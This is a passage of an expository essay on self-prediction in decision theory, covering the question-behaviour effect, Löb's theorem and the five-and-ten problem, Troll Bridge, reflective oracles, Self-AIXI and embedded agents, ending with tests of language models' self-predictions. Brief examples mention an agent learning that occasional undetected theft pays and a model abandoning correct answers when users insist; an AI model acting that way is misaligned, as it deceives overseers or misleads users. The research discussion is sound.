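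Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned 60 students the evening before the 1984 presidential election. They asked 32 students, chosen at random, to predict whether they would vote, and all 32 said they would. Counting a few students who said they had voted elsewhere, 87.5 per cent of this group voted, compared with 64.3 per cent of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and a similar experiment on registering to vote found no significant effect. The callers also asked students who said they would vote to give a reason for voting, which might have influenced them too.

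Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting experiment with a larger group that was more representative of American voters. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, callers asked each person, at random, for a prediction, a reason for voting, both or neither. None of these questions significantly affected turnout.

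Researchers now study the effects of many kinds of questions about behaviour, not only those that ask for a prediction. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which fell to 0.15 when they adjusted for studies probably left unpublished. Questions that asked for a prediction had an average effect of 0.29, but there was no significant effect on risky or undesirable behaviour.

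The effect is smaller in more careful studies. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, found an average effect of 0.14 across 94 tests, but only 0.07 in the tests with a low risk of bias. If half of a group would do something unasked, an effect of 0.07 means that roughly 53 per cent would do it after being asked. The eight tests on voting showed no significant effect. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on Wood and colleagues' paper, reported that the only preregistered trial in their own review of health behaviour found no effect. Two later large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, also found none.

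Some people may resist their own forecasts. Spangenberg and Greenwald describe a study in which 53 per cent of university alumni predicted that they would pledge a donation, but only 46 per cent did, the same share as among those who hadn't made a prediction. The researchers suggested that the alumni had seen the request for a prediction as an attempt to manipulate them.

A small effect of this kind would only slightly change the forecast a person should make about herself. If the smoker's chance of quitting rises steadily from 30 per cent when she is certain she will fail to 40 per cent when she is certain she will succeed, then f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p. The only fixed point is one-third, so she can correctly predict that she has a one in three chance of quitting.

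## Agents that can prove what they will do

A computer program that chooses by reasoning about its own code can run into trouble if it learns too much about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own program and also the program of its surroundings, which pays out whichever bill it takes. The agent chooses like this:

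1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x is greater than y.
2. If you find one, take the 5.
3. If you don't, take the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though you would expect it to find none.

The problem is that in the logic the agent uses, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if you are going to order the white wine instead of the red, the statement "if I order the red, the restaurant will burn down" is true. A diner wouldn't treat that as a reason to avoid the red, but the agent treats statements like this as information about what each act would lead to.

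### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A statement is provable if such a derivation exists, whether or not anyone has found it. The usual system in this literature is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA can also express claims such as "this program outputs 5" and "PA proves A".

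If PA's axioms are true, then everything it proves is true. You might therefore expect PA to prove, for every statement A, that if A is provable then A is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that it can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

If PA proves "if A is provable, then A", then PA proves A.

According to an article in Inference, Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a statement H that means "H is provable". PA easily proves "if H is provable, then H", because H means that H is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H.

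The proof of the theorem uses another statement that refers to itself:

1. Suppose PA proves "if A is provable, then A".
2. Let L be the statement "if L is provable, then A".
3. If L is provable, then PA can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of A. So if L is provable, A is provable.
4. By the first step, it follows that if L is provable, then A.
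5. But that is L itself, and PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so PA proves L.
6. By the third step, PA proves A.

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1.

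### Why the agent takes the 5

Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent will then find a proof that favours the 5, so it will take the 5.
2. It will get 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It won't take the 10, so the second half of S is true because its condition is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can prove this by examining the two programs.
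5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. So the agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid and S is true. The agent rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking it would yield 0, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the 10. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

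*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. The agent acts on a proof only after checking that it is valid, but the other program can still manipulate it into taking the worse option by searching for a proof that the worse option is best. Löb's theorem guarantees that the program will find one.

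### What the derivation assumes about the search

The agent above looks only for proofs that favour the 5 and takes the 10 by default. If you swapped the bills in its program, the same reasoning would lead it to take the 10. A fairer agent would look for proofs of what each act yields and take the bill with the higher proven payoff.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows what the derivation needs to work for such an agent. If PA proves that the agent won't take the 10, it also proves "if I take the 10, I get 0", "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get a million". To conclude that it will take the 5, the agent has to know that it would find a proof of the first statement before proofs of the others. Without some restriction like this, the agent could also prove in the same way that it takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

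An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 in the simple problem, because it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But if the environment does a long calculation before paying out the $10, the proof of what each bill pays has to go through that calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it relies only on the agent not taking the $10. The spurious proof may then be shorter, in which case trying short proofs first leads the agent to find it first and leave the $10.

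Demski and Garrabrant use this problem to show that nobody has a good account of what it would mean for a known program to do something it won't do. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will get stuck this way.

### Certainty and the crowding-out thesis

An agent that has proved it will take the 5 can learn nothing from statements that begin "if I take the 10", because all of them are true. Agents that use probabilities have a similar difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability 0 to every act the agent won't take, so using the ratio definition to calculate a probability conditional on such an act means dividing 0 by 0.

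This supports something like the weak thesis, but not for the reason Levi's vacuity argument gives. Levi thought that an act you are certain not to do is no longer available to you. Here the agent could still take the $10 bill in the ordinary sense, but its certainty that it won't has spoiled the comparison that would have led it to take the bill.

The strong thesis gets no support from this. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to taking the 10, and is sure that it would get 10 for doing so. Then

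P(get 10 | take 10) = 0.3 / 0.3 = 1,

and the comparison works. It would work equally well with a probability of 0.001.

Certainty also does no harm if you are certain you will choose the better option. If you know you will take the $10, you may have strange ideas about what taking the $5 would involve, such as having gone blind, but Demski and Garrabrant note that you will still take the $10. The formal agent instead has strange ideas about taking the $10.

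A causal decision theorist might say the agent should never have reasoned this way, since causal theory doesn't divide by the probability of an act. In one standard version, you draw a diagram of causes and effects, cut the links that lead into your act, and work out what follows from setting the act to each option. Soares and Fallenstein object that it isn't clear how to draw the diagram for an agent whose act results from many transistors, possibly spread over several machines. The method also goes wrong when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Cutting the links into one copy's act leaves the other's unchanged, so the agent considers impossible cases in which the two act differently. Soares and Fallenstein would rather change the program's output wherever it runs, but knew of no satisfactory way to define this.

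An agent can compare its options badly even when it is uncertain what it will do. Suppose an agent can go left for a payoff of 5 or right for a payoff of 10. It goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and the damage reduces its payoff by 100. The probability of its going right is tiny but above 0, so the conditional probabilities are well defined. Given that it goes right, it expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. But going right doesn't cause the damage, and an undamaged agent that went right would get 10. The agent correctly treated going right as evidence of damage, but it needed to work out what going right would cause.

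### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

Vladimir Nesov suggested a way to stop an agent from proving what it will do. Vladimir Slepnev (2011) sets it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, which asks what would follow if the agent's program produced a given output, including any effects on copies and predictors of the agent. Slepnev's agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether PA proves a given statement, so it never has to search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Its rules are:

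1. If PA proves that you won't do some act, do that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each act that PA proves you will get if you do it.
3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

If PA proves only true statements, the agent never uses its first rule, because using it would mean doing something PA had proved it wouldn't do. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "if I take the 10, I get 10" from the program of the surroundings alone. If PA also proved "if I take the 10, I get 0", the two statements would together imply that the agent doesn't take the 10, and the first rule excludes any proof of that. So the agent finds only the real payoffs and takes the 10. Slepnev shows in the same way that the agent takes only the closed box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's own program.

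This rule, called "playing chicken with the universe" or the chicken rule, makes the agent contrapredictive towards its own proofs. An observer who assumes that PA proves only truths can easily prove that the agent will take the 10. The agent can't prove this using PA, so the observer can know something about the choice that the agent can't.

Benson-Tilsen shows that nothing milder is sure to work for agents of this type that know their search order. Suppose the agent tries possible payoffs for each act one at a time and records the first one it can prove. If PA proved that the agent won't take the 10, any payoff for taking the 10 would be provable, so the agent would record whichever it tried first.

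- If it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, the spurious argument works and it takes the 5.
- If it tries the highest possible payoff first for every act, then any act it had proved it wouldn't do would look unbeatable, and it would do it.

Trying the highest payoff first therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only order that guarantees the best act whatever the real payoffs are.

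He still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to do any act that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only ensure that every act has an infinitely small probability.

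### Exploring at random

An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly could occasionally act at random to see what each act leads to. This is called epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of acting at random. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds, and picks a bill by coin toss when it does, it will take the $10 at random about 50 times in 10,000 rounds. It will see that it gets $10 each time, regardless of what it had proved.

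For this to work, the agent must be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat the exploration rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about other rounds. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This is the chicken rule again, except that it applies when the agent gives an action a small probability, rather than when it proves that it won't take the action.

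Exploration shows an agent what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants a guard who won't steal. A random theft once in a thousand nights might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or attributes it to a fault. The agent could then learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if its program made it steal routinely, the interviewer would see that and wouldn't hire it.

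### Logical induction

Another approach is to give the agent better probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved, including statements about itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities over time. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method could make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no fast method can predict distant digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the statement that a particular distant digit is a 7.

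Suppose there is a statement for each day that reads "today the inductor gives this statement a probability below 80 per cent". If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true and the share is worth $1, so traders buy. If the price is 80 cents or more, the statement is false and the share is worthless, so they sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probabilities for such statements approach 80 per cent over time.

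These statements behave like the strict contrarian. Each day's statement is either true or false, and anyone who could see the exact price would know which. But the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no fast method can tell which side it is on. Over time, the share of true statements keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

This also applies to choices. Suppose an agent takes the $10 on exactly the days when it gives itself a probability below one-half of taking it. If the agent uses a logical inductor to make these forecasts, the inductor will learn to give probabilities close to one-half. So, contrary to the strong thesis, even an agent that acts against its own forecasts can have a reasonable credence about what it will do.

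Logical induction only partly solves the five-and-ten problem. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions and uses its resources inefficiently. Their guarantees are about the long run, so they don't ensure that its probabilities are accurate on a particular day. And an agent that almost never takes an action gets little evidence to correct its beliefs about what would follow if it did. An agent that uses a logical inductor to choose therefore still needs some form of exploration.

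### Troll Bridge

All of these repairs have difficulty with a problem that *Troll Bridge* credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for wading through the stream instead.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains an earlier form of this problem, with an agent that does the risky act only if PA proves that it will pay off. Applied to the bridge, the agent can reason like this:

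1. Suppose I cross. Then PA has proved "if I cross, I get 10".
2. PA can also check what my program does, so it proves that I cross, and therefore that I get 10.
3. I get 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that. So PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if I cross, I get −10.

The agent wades through the stream. Unlike the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, this reasoning doesn't depend on the agent knowing what it will do. PA can't prove that this agent won't cross, because such a proof would show that there is something PA doesn't prove. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would again have proved its own consistency. An agent can therefore be uncertain about its act and still reach strange conclusions about what the act would lead to.

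A reader commenting on *Troll Bridge* thinks this reasoning is sane. It is at least understandable in an agent that acts only on proof, since such an agent can never prove that the bridge is safe. The reasoning is harder to defend in an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose the agent is certain of whatever it can prove, crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0 (the chicken rule), and otherwise maximizes expected utility. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let T be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

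1. Suppose T is provable. Then the agent is certain of T, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading.
2. If it crosses anyway, it can only be because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if T is provable, T is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, T is provable, and the agent doesn't cross.

If the agent thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that its logic was unsound, and that the bridge would blow up only in that case, crossing would have an expected value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98 points. But it never makes this calculation, because it is already certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

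Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random to explore. The same proof works, because if T is provable, the agent crosses only when it is exploring or following the chicken rule, and it gets −10 in both cases. Its experience then seems to confirm the proof. In 10,000 rounds, it might cross at random 50 times and get blown up every time, but never find out what would happen if it crossed because it expected to do well.

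*Troll Bridge* states, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent that uses logical induction does no better in the end. It may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, then find the argument and stop. A simple learning program that does not reason about proofs could do better. If it initially predicts a good reward for crossing, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

The agent mistakenly treats its own crossing as evidence that something is wrong with it. *Troll Bridge* compares this to giving up harmless smoking in cases like Spohn's cancer gene example. A chess player makes a similar mistake if she rejects a queen sacrifice, reasoning that only bad players sacrifice their queens and that a bad player would go on to lose. She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it is bad.

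Dropping the chicken rule would block this argument but allow the spurious proofs again. Alternatively, the agent's beliefs could follow its proofs only loosely. If a proof of T didn't settle what the agent would do, the agent might still cross for a good reason and get 10, so T would no longer follow from its own provability. But beliefs normally become more accurate when they follow proofs more closely, and it is hard to see why an agent should avoid this just because it would then choose worse.

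More recent work has also moved from proof to probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier research on this question required agents to prove that their actions met some criterion, which led to serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that these obstacles don't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. However, an agent that reasons with probabilities still won't cross the troll's bridge if it is certain of everything it can prove.

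## Learning agents that forecast their own actions

An agent can learn to predict what it will do from a record of its past actions, without proving anything about its program. Your friend learned to predict your wine orders the same way. Researchers have designed ideal agents that do this, mostly by changing an earlier design called AIXI, which predicts its surroundings but not itself.

### Why AIXI can't predict an agent like itself

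The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of an agent that could learn to do well in any computable environment. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are environments that programs can describe, and it gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. If an environment's shortest description is 10 bits long, its weight is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes's rule after each percept and chooses the action that begins the best plan.

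AIXI learns to predict accurately if the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The weight AIXI initially gives the true environment limits its total expected error. If that weight is 1/1,024, the expected error over AIXI's lifetime is at most 10 bits, which is the error from giving a probability of one-half to each of ten events that were certain to happen.

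*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIXI lacks a "grain of truth" when its environment contains another AIXI. To choose an action, AIXI has to compare sums over infinitely many environments, which no program can do, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among the worlds it considers. AIXI also has no hypotheses about its own actions, because it treats them as inputs to the environment.

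Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a list of policies the other might follow, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far. Ann's best policy depends on her list, and it may not be on Ben's. If Ben adds it, his best policy may change, so Ann has to add that one, which may change hers again. They need lists that already include the policies that are best given those lists.

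### Reflective oracles

Ann could try to predict Ben by running his program. But if Ben's program also runs hers, neither program may ever finish, a regress that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares to the game of matching pennies. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the regress with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. Each question has the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle follows these rules:

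- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a contrary program to show why the last rule matters. The program asks the oracle whether the program is more than 50 per cent likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below one-half, the program would be more likely than not to output 1, so the oracle would always answer yes and a would be 1, a contradiction. If a were above one-half, the oracle would always answer no and a would be 0, which is also a contradiction. So a must be exactly one-half.

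The program can't make the oracle wrong by querying it twice. Suppose it outputs 0 only if both answers are yes, so that it outputs 1 with probability 1 − a², where a is the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle then answers yes about 71 per cent of the time, and the program still outputs 1 exactly half the time. When your friend announced a 5/6 chance that you would order the white, her forecast could be correct only if you randomized. Here the oracle randomizes, and the program only responds to its answers.

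The same method works for matching pennies, where Ann wins if the two coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more than 50 per cent likely to play heads, then plays the best response to the answer. The only consistent result is that both play heads half the time, which is also the game's Nash equilibrium. The oracle lets Fallenstein and colleagues build a foundation for game theory in which other players are an ordinary part of the environment.

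A fixed-point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists. An oracle can be described by a table that lists its probability of answering yes to every possible question. The table determines how programs that consult the oracle behave, and their behaviour determines which tables would be correct. A reflective oracle is a table that is correct given the behaviour it produces. As a program's chance of outputting 1 rises past the threshold p in a question, the correct answer jumps from no to yes, but at exactly p the oracle may answer yes with any probability. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that allow a range of values like this, and a version of it for infinitely many questions guarantees that at least one reflective oracle exists.

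No program can calculate this table. If a program A could, another program B could use A to look up what the oracle would probably answer about B and then do the opposite, as in the ordinary diagonal argument.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can make guesses that converge on the right answer, although there may be no way to tell when a guess is good enough. For example, you can guess that a program will run forever and change your guess if it stops. According to Meulemans and colleagues, this work solved the grain-of-truth problem for versions of AIXI that use the oracle. These agents can include each other among their hypotheses and learn to predict each other.

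### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that has a list of possible environments and a list of policies it might be following. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that gave that action a high probability. It then chooses the action that would be best if it behaved as predicted from then on.

Suppose an agent can take 3 points now or give up 1 point to take a course, which will be worth 10 points if it practises afterwards. AIXI plans to make the best choice later too, so it values the course at 10 − 1 = 9. If Self-AIXI gives itself a 20 per cent chance of practising, it values the course at 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 and takes the 3 points. If it gives itself a 50 per cent chance, it values the course at 4 and chooses the course. The forecast affects what the agent does now, but it is about a later action, and even Levi allows a deliberator to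 make forecasts of that kind.

Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead before relying on its forecast of its own actions. As it learns that it usually takes the action that looks best one step ahead, its forecast starts to include that step of planning. Looking one step ahead and then relying on the new forecast is like looking two steps ahead, and so on. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, in which a program gradually corrects its estimates of how much reward to expect.

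Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI. One assumption, which they didn't prove, is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself cover its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues later showed that reflective oracles make this possible, as did *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

Another assumption is roughly that the agent's forecast isn't much further from the best plan after an unusual action than after its usual ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail, and that Self-AIXI may then never learn to act as well as AIXI, even though it has a grain of truth. In the course example, an agent could get stuck because it expects not to practise, so it never takes the course and never finds out whether it would have practised.

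### Predicting actions and percepts together

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, go a step further by putting the agent inside its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Averaging over the universes, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, gives the agent two things:

- a self-model, P(a | h), which is the probability that it will take action a given the history h so far
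- an environment model, P(e | h, a), which is the probability of percept e if it takes action a.

Self-AIXI predicts both its actions and its percepts, but it learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. The embedded agent can use both actions and percepts to learn about its policy and its environment. Suppose it is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with another agent and thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, each player has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, and in the other, each has a 10 per cent chance. The agent's self-model gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 that it will cooperate. If it cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.18.

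The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its environment model. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy the embedded best response. Choosing this way is a form of evidential decision theory because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the other player.

A grain of truth is harder to guarantee here, because the true universe includes the agent. Changing the agent's initial beliefs may change what it does, and so what it has to predict. An agent whose hypotheses were ordinary programs that also predicted its own actions would have AIXI's problem again, because its behaviour would be too complicated for any of those programs to reproduce.

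Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. They prove that the new oracle exists too. It offers a more natural way to handle programs that never finish, but every agent has to start with the same beliefs, and none can plan infinitely far ahead.

If the agent has a grain of truth and never completely rules out any action, its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Those percepts include whatever it can observe of other agents that are predicting it in turn.

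### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let c be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent does, and d the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. The embedded agent calculates:

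V(cooperate) = 2c

V(defect) = 3d + 1 × (1 − d) = 1 + 2d

So it cooperates if c − d is more than one-half. With an exact copy, c is 1 and d is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. In the two-universe example, the players are only similar, but cooperating is still worth more (1.64) than defecting (1.36).

A causal reasoner assigns the same probability q to its twin cooperating whichever action it takes itself, because its action doesn't influence the twin's. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so two causal reasoners both defect and get 1 each.

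The agent may not know that it is playing against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gives some probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise expects the other's policy to be an independent draw from the same pool as its own. If s is the agent's probability of cooperating according to its self-model, then:

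c = α + (1 − α)s

d = (1 − α)s

The difference between c and d is α, so the agent cooperates only if α is above one-half. But the agents always make the same move, which is evidence that they are copies. Suppose α starts at 0.3, half the pool would defect in the first round, and 30 per cent would defect in both of the first two rounds when the other player does the same:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of the pool that would have defected throughout | α | Next move |
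|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | Defect |
| 1 | 50% | 0.46 | Defect |
| 2 | 30% | 0.59 | Cooperate |

From then on, they always cooperate. But if at least 3/7 of the pool would keep defecting forever, α never rises above one-half and the agents never cooperate. So whether they cooperate depends on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue from simplicity that α should start high, because two identical agents take about half as long to describe as two different ones. A causal reasoner could accept this argument and still defect.

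Cooperation doesn't require self-prediction either. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with no self-model will cooperate if it gives enough weight to the possibility that its environment copies its moves. It then mistakenly believes that its own action causes the other player to cooperate.

### Equilibria and untried actions

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agents do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come as close as you like to such an equilibrium if they play a game for long enough. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to share a rule for what would follow from actions that none of them takes. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The idea builds on Spohn's dependency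 equilibria.

The shared rule matters because agents that always cooperate get no evidence about defecting. Suppose an agent gives 0.999 to both players cooperating and 0.001 to both defecting. Then

P(twin defects | agent defects) = 0.001 / 0.001 = 1,

so it expects only 1 from defecting. If it gave the 0.001 to defecting while the twin cooperates, it would expect 3 from defecting. The two agents' forecasts of their own actions are identical, but they come to opposite conclusions about what to do. The second agent would defect and soon discover whether it was right, while the first would never find out.

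Meulemans and colleagues handle actions with a probability of 0 as Spohn does, by giving them a small probability and letting it shrink to 0. This makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't determine what the agent should believe about such actions. An agent might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would show that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It would then never depart from that behaviour, so the belief would never be corrected. The five-and-ten problem is similar, except that the agent relies on a proof instead of a belief.

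The problem is serious when agents also have to learn what rewards they will get. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the agents have learned to act well. More exploration could correct their beliefs, but random actions can permanently damage an agent, and nobody has yet worked out a safe way for embedded agents to explore.

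### Whether the forecasts are credences

An embedded agent looks like a counterexample to the crowding-out thesis, since it has a probability for each of its actions until it acts. It couldn't easily give these probabilities up. In the two-universe example, its 0.5 probability of cooperating follows from how likely it thinks each universe is and how likely it is to cooperate in each. To avoid this, it would have to stop having probabilities for the universes, and then it couldn't predict the other player.

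This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that act credences are incoherent. It is less effective against someone who defines credences by betting, because Levi's betting argument applies to this agent too. If the agent was going to cooperate anyway, it would pay almost the whole stake for a small bet on cooperating, even if its self-model gave cooperating a probability of only 0.3. Liu and Price could therefore say that the self-model is like a digital assistant, which predicts what you will do without being part of the agent that decides. But the agent's self-model and its beliefs about the world come from the same set of hypotheses, so it is hard to treat only the latter as the agent's own.

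The embedded agent also supports Spohn's claim that act credences are no use in choosing. The agent's probability s of cooperating cancels out of the difference in value between cooperating and defecting, which is 2(c − d) − 1, or 2α − 1 in the repeated game. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the embedded best response always ignores the self-model. Their agents that plan only a few steps ahead do use the self-model, but only to predict their later actions, as Self-AIXI does. Ignoring the self-model when choosing also fits Joyce's view that a deliberator may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, although Joyce wouldn't let the agent treat its move as a reason to expect the twin to match it.

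A defender of the strong thesis could also deny that the ideal agent deliberates. The agent's best response is the result of an infinite calculation, and the theory doesn't describe the agent partway through it. The choice between the Riesling and the Chablis is a better counterexample, because in that case you are clearly still deliberating.

The requirement that the agent never rule out an action resembles Levi's version of the weak thesis. Meulemans and colleagues connect it with free will. They argue that even in a deterministic universe, several actions are possible from the agent's point of view because it is uncertain which policy it is following. But an agent can choose even when it is almost certain what it will do. One that always cooperates can become 99.9 per cent sure that it will cooperate again, and it still chooses by comparing the two actions.

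### What this suggests about foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues think their theory is relevant to foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. A foundation model used as an agent can predict both its own actions and its observations, much as the embedded agent does. Many AI agents share the same underlying model, so what one does is evidence about what the others will do. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that agents that take this into account might coordinate with very little communication.

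Meulemans and colleagues support this with theorems about ideal agents that nobody can build. Real models learn by gradual adjustment on batches of data, and making them approximate the Bayesian learning that the theorems require is an open problem. The researchers expect that practical versions will usually lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain. Their agents predict each other consistently only because they all consult the same oracle, and separately developed systems have no equivalent.

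The embedded agent's planner can choose an action to which its self-model assigns a low probability. A language model that writes by sampling from its own predictions has no separate planner, so its probabilities for the next word are the actual chances that it will write each word. Forecasting a whole answer before writing it is a different task, because the probabilities for later words depend on which earlier words the model chooses.

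## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Suppose you ask a language model whether it would abandon a correct answer if a user insisted that the answer was wrong, and it answers no. You can test this prediction by putting the model in that situation many times and counting how often it abandons a correct answer. Researchers run such tests to learn how accurately models predict their own behaviour, and whether they have privileged access, meaning that they can use information about themselves that an equally informed observer can't.

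### Comparing a model with an equally informed observer

A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without privileged access. For example, if most language models give in to insistent users, a model can use what it has learned about language models in general to predict that it will too. The standard test therefore compares the model's predictions about itself with those of another model that has the same information about it.

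The other model may simply be a worse forecaster, so a fair test has each model forecast both. Suppose models A and B make these percentages of correct forecasts:

| | About A | About B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 |

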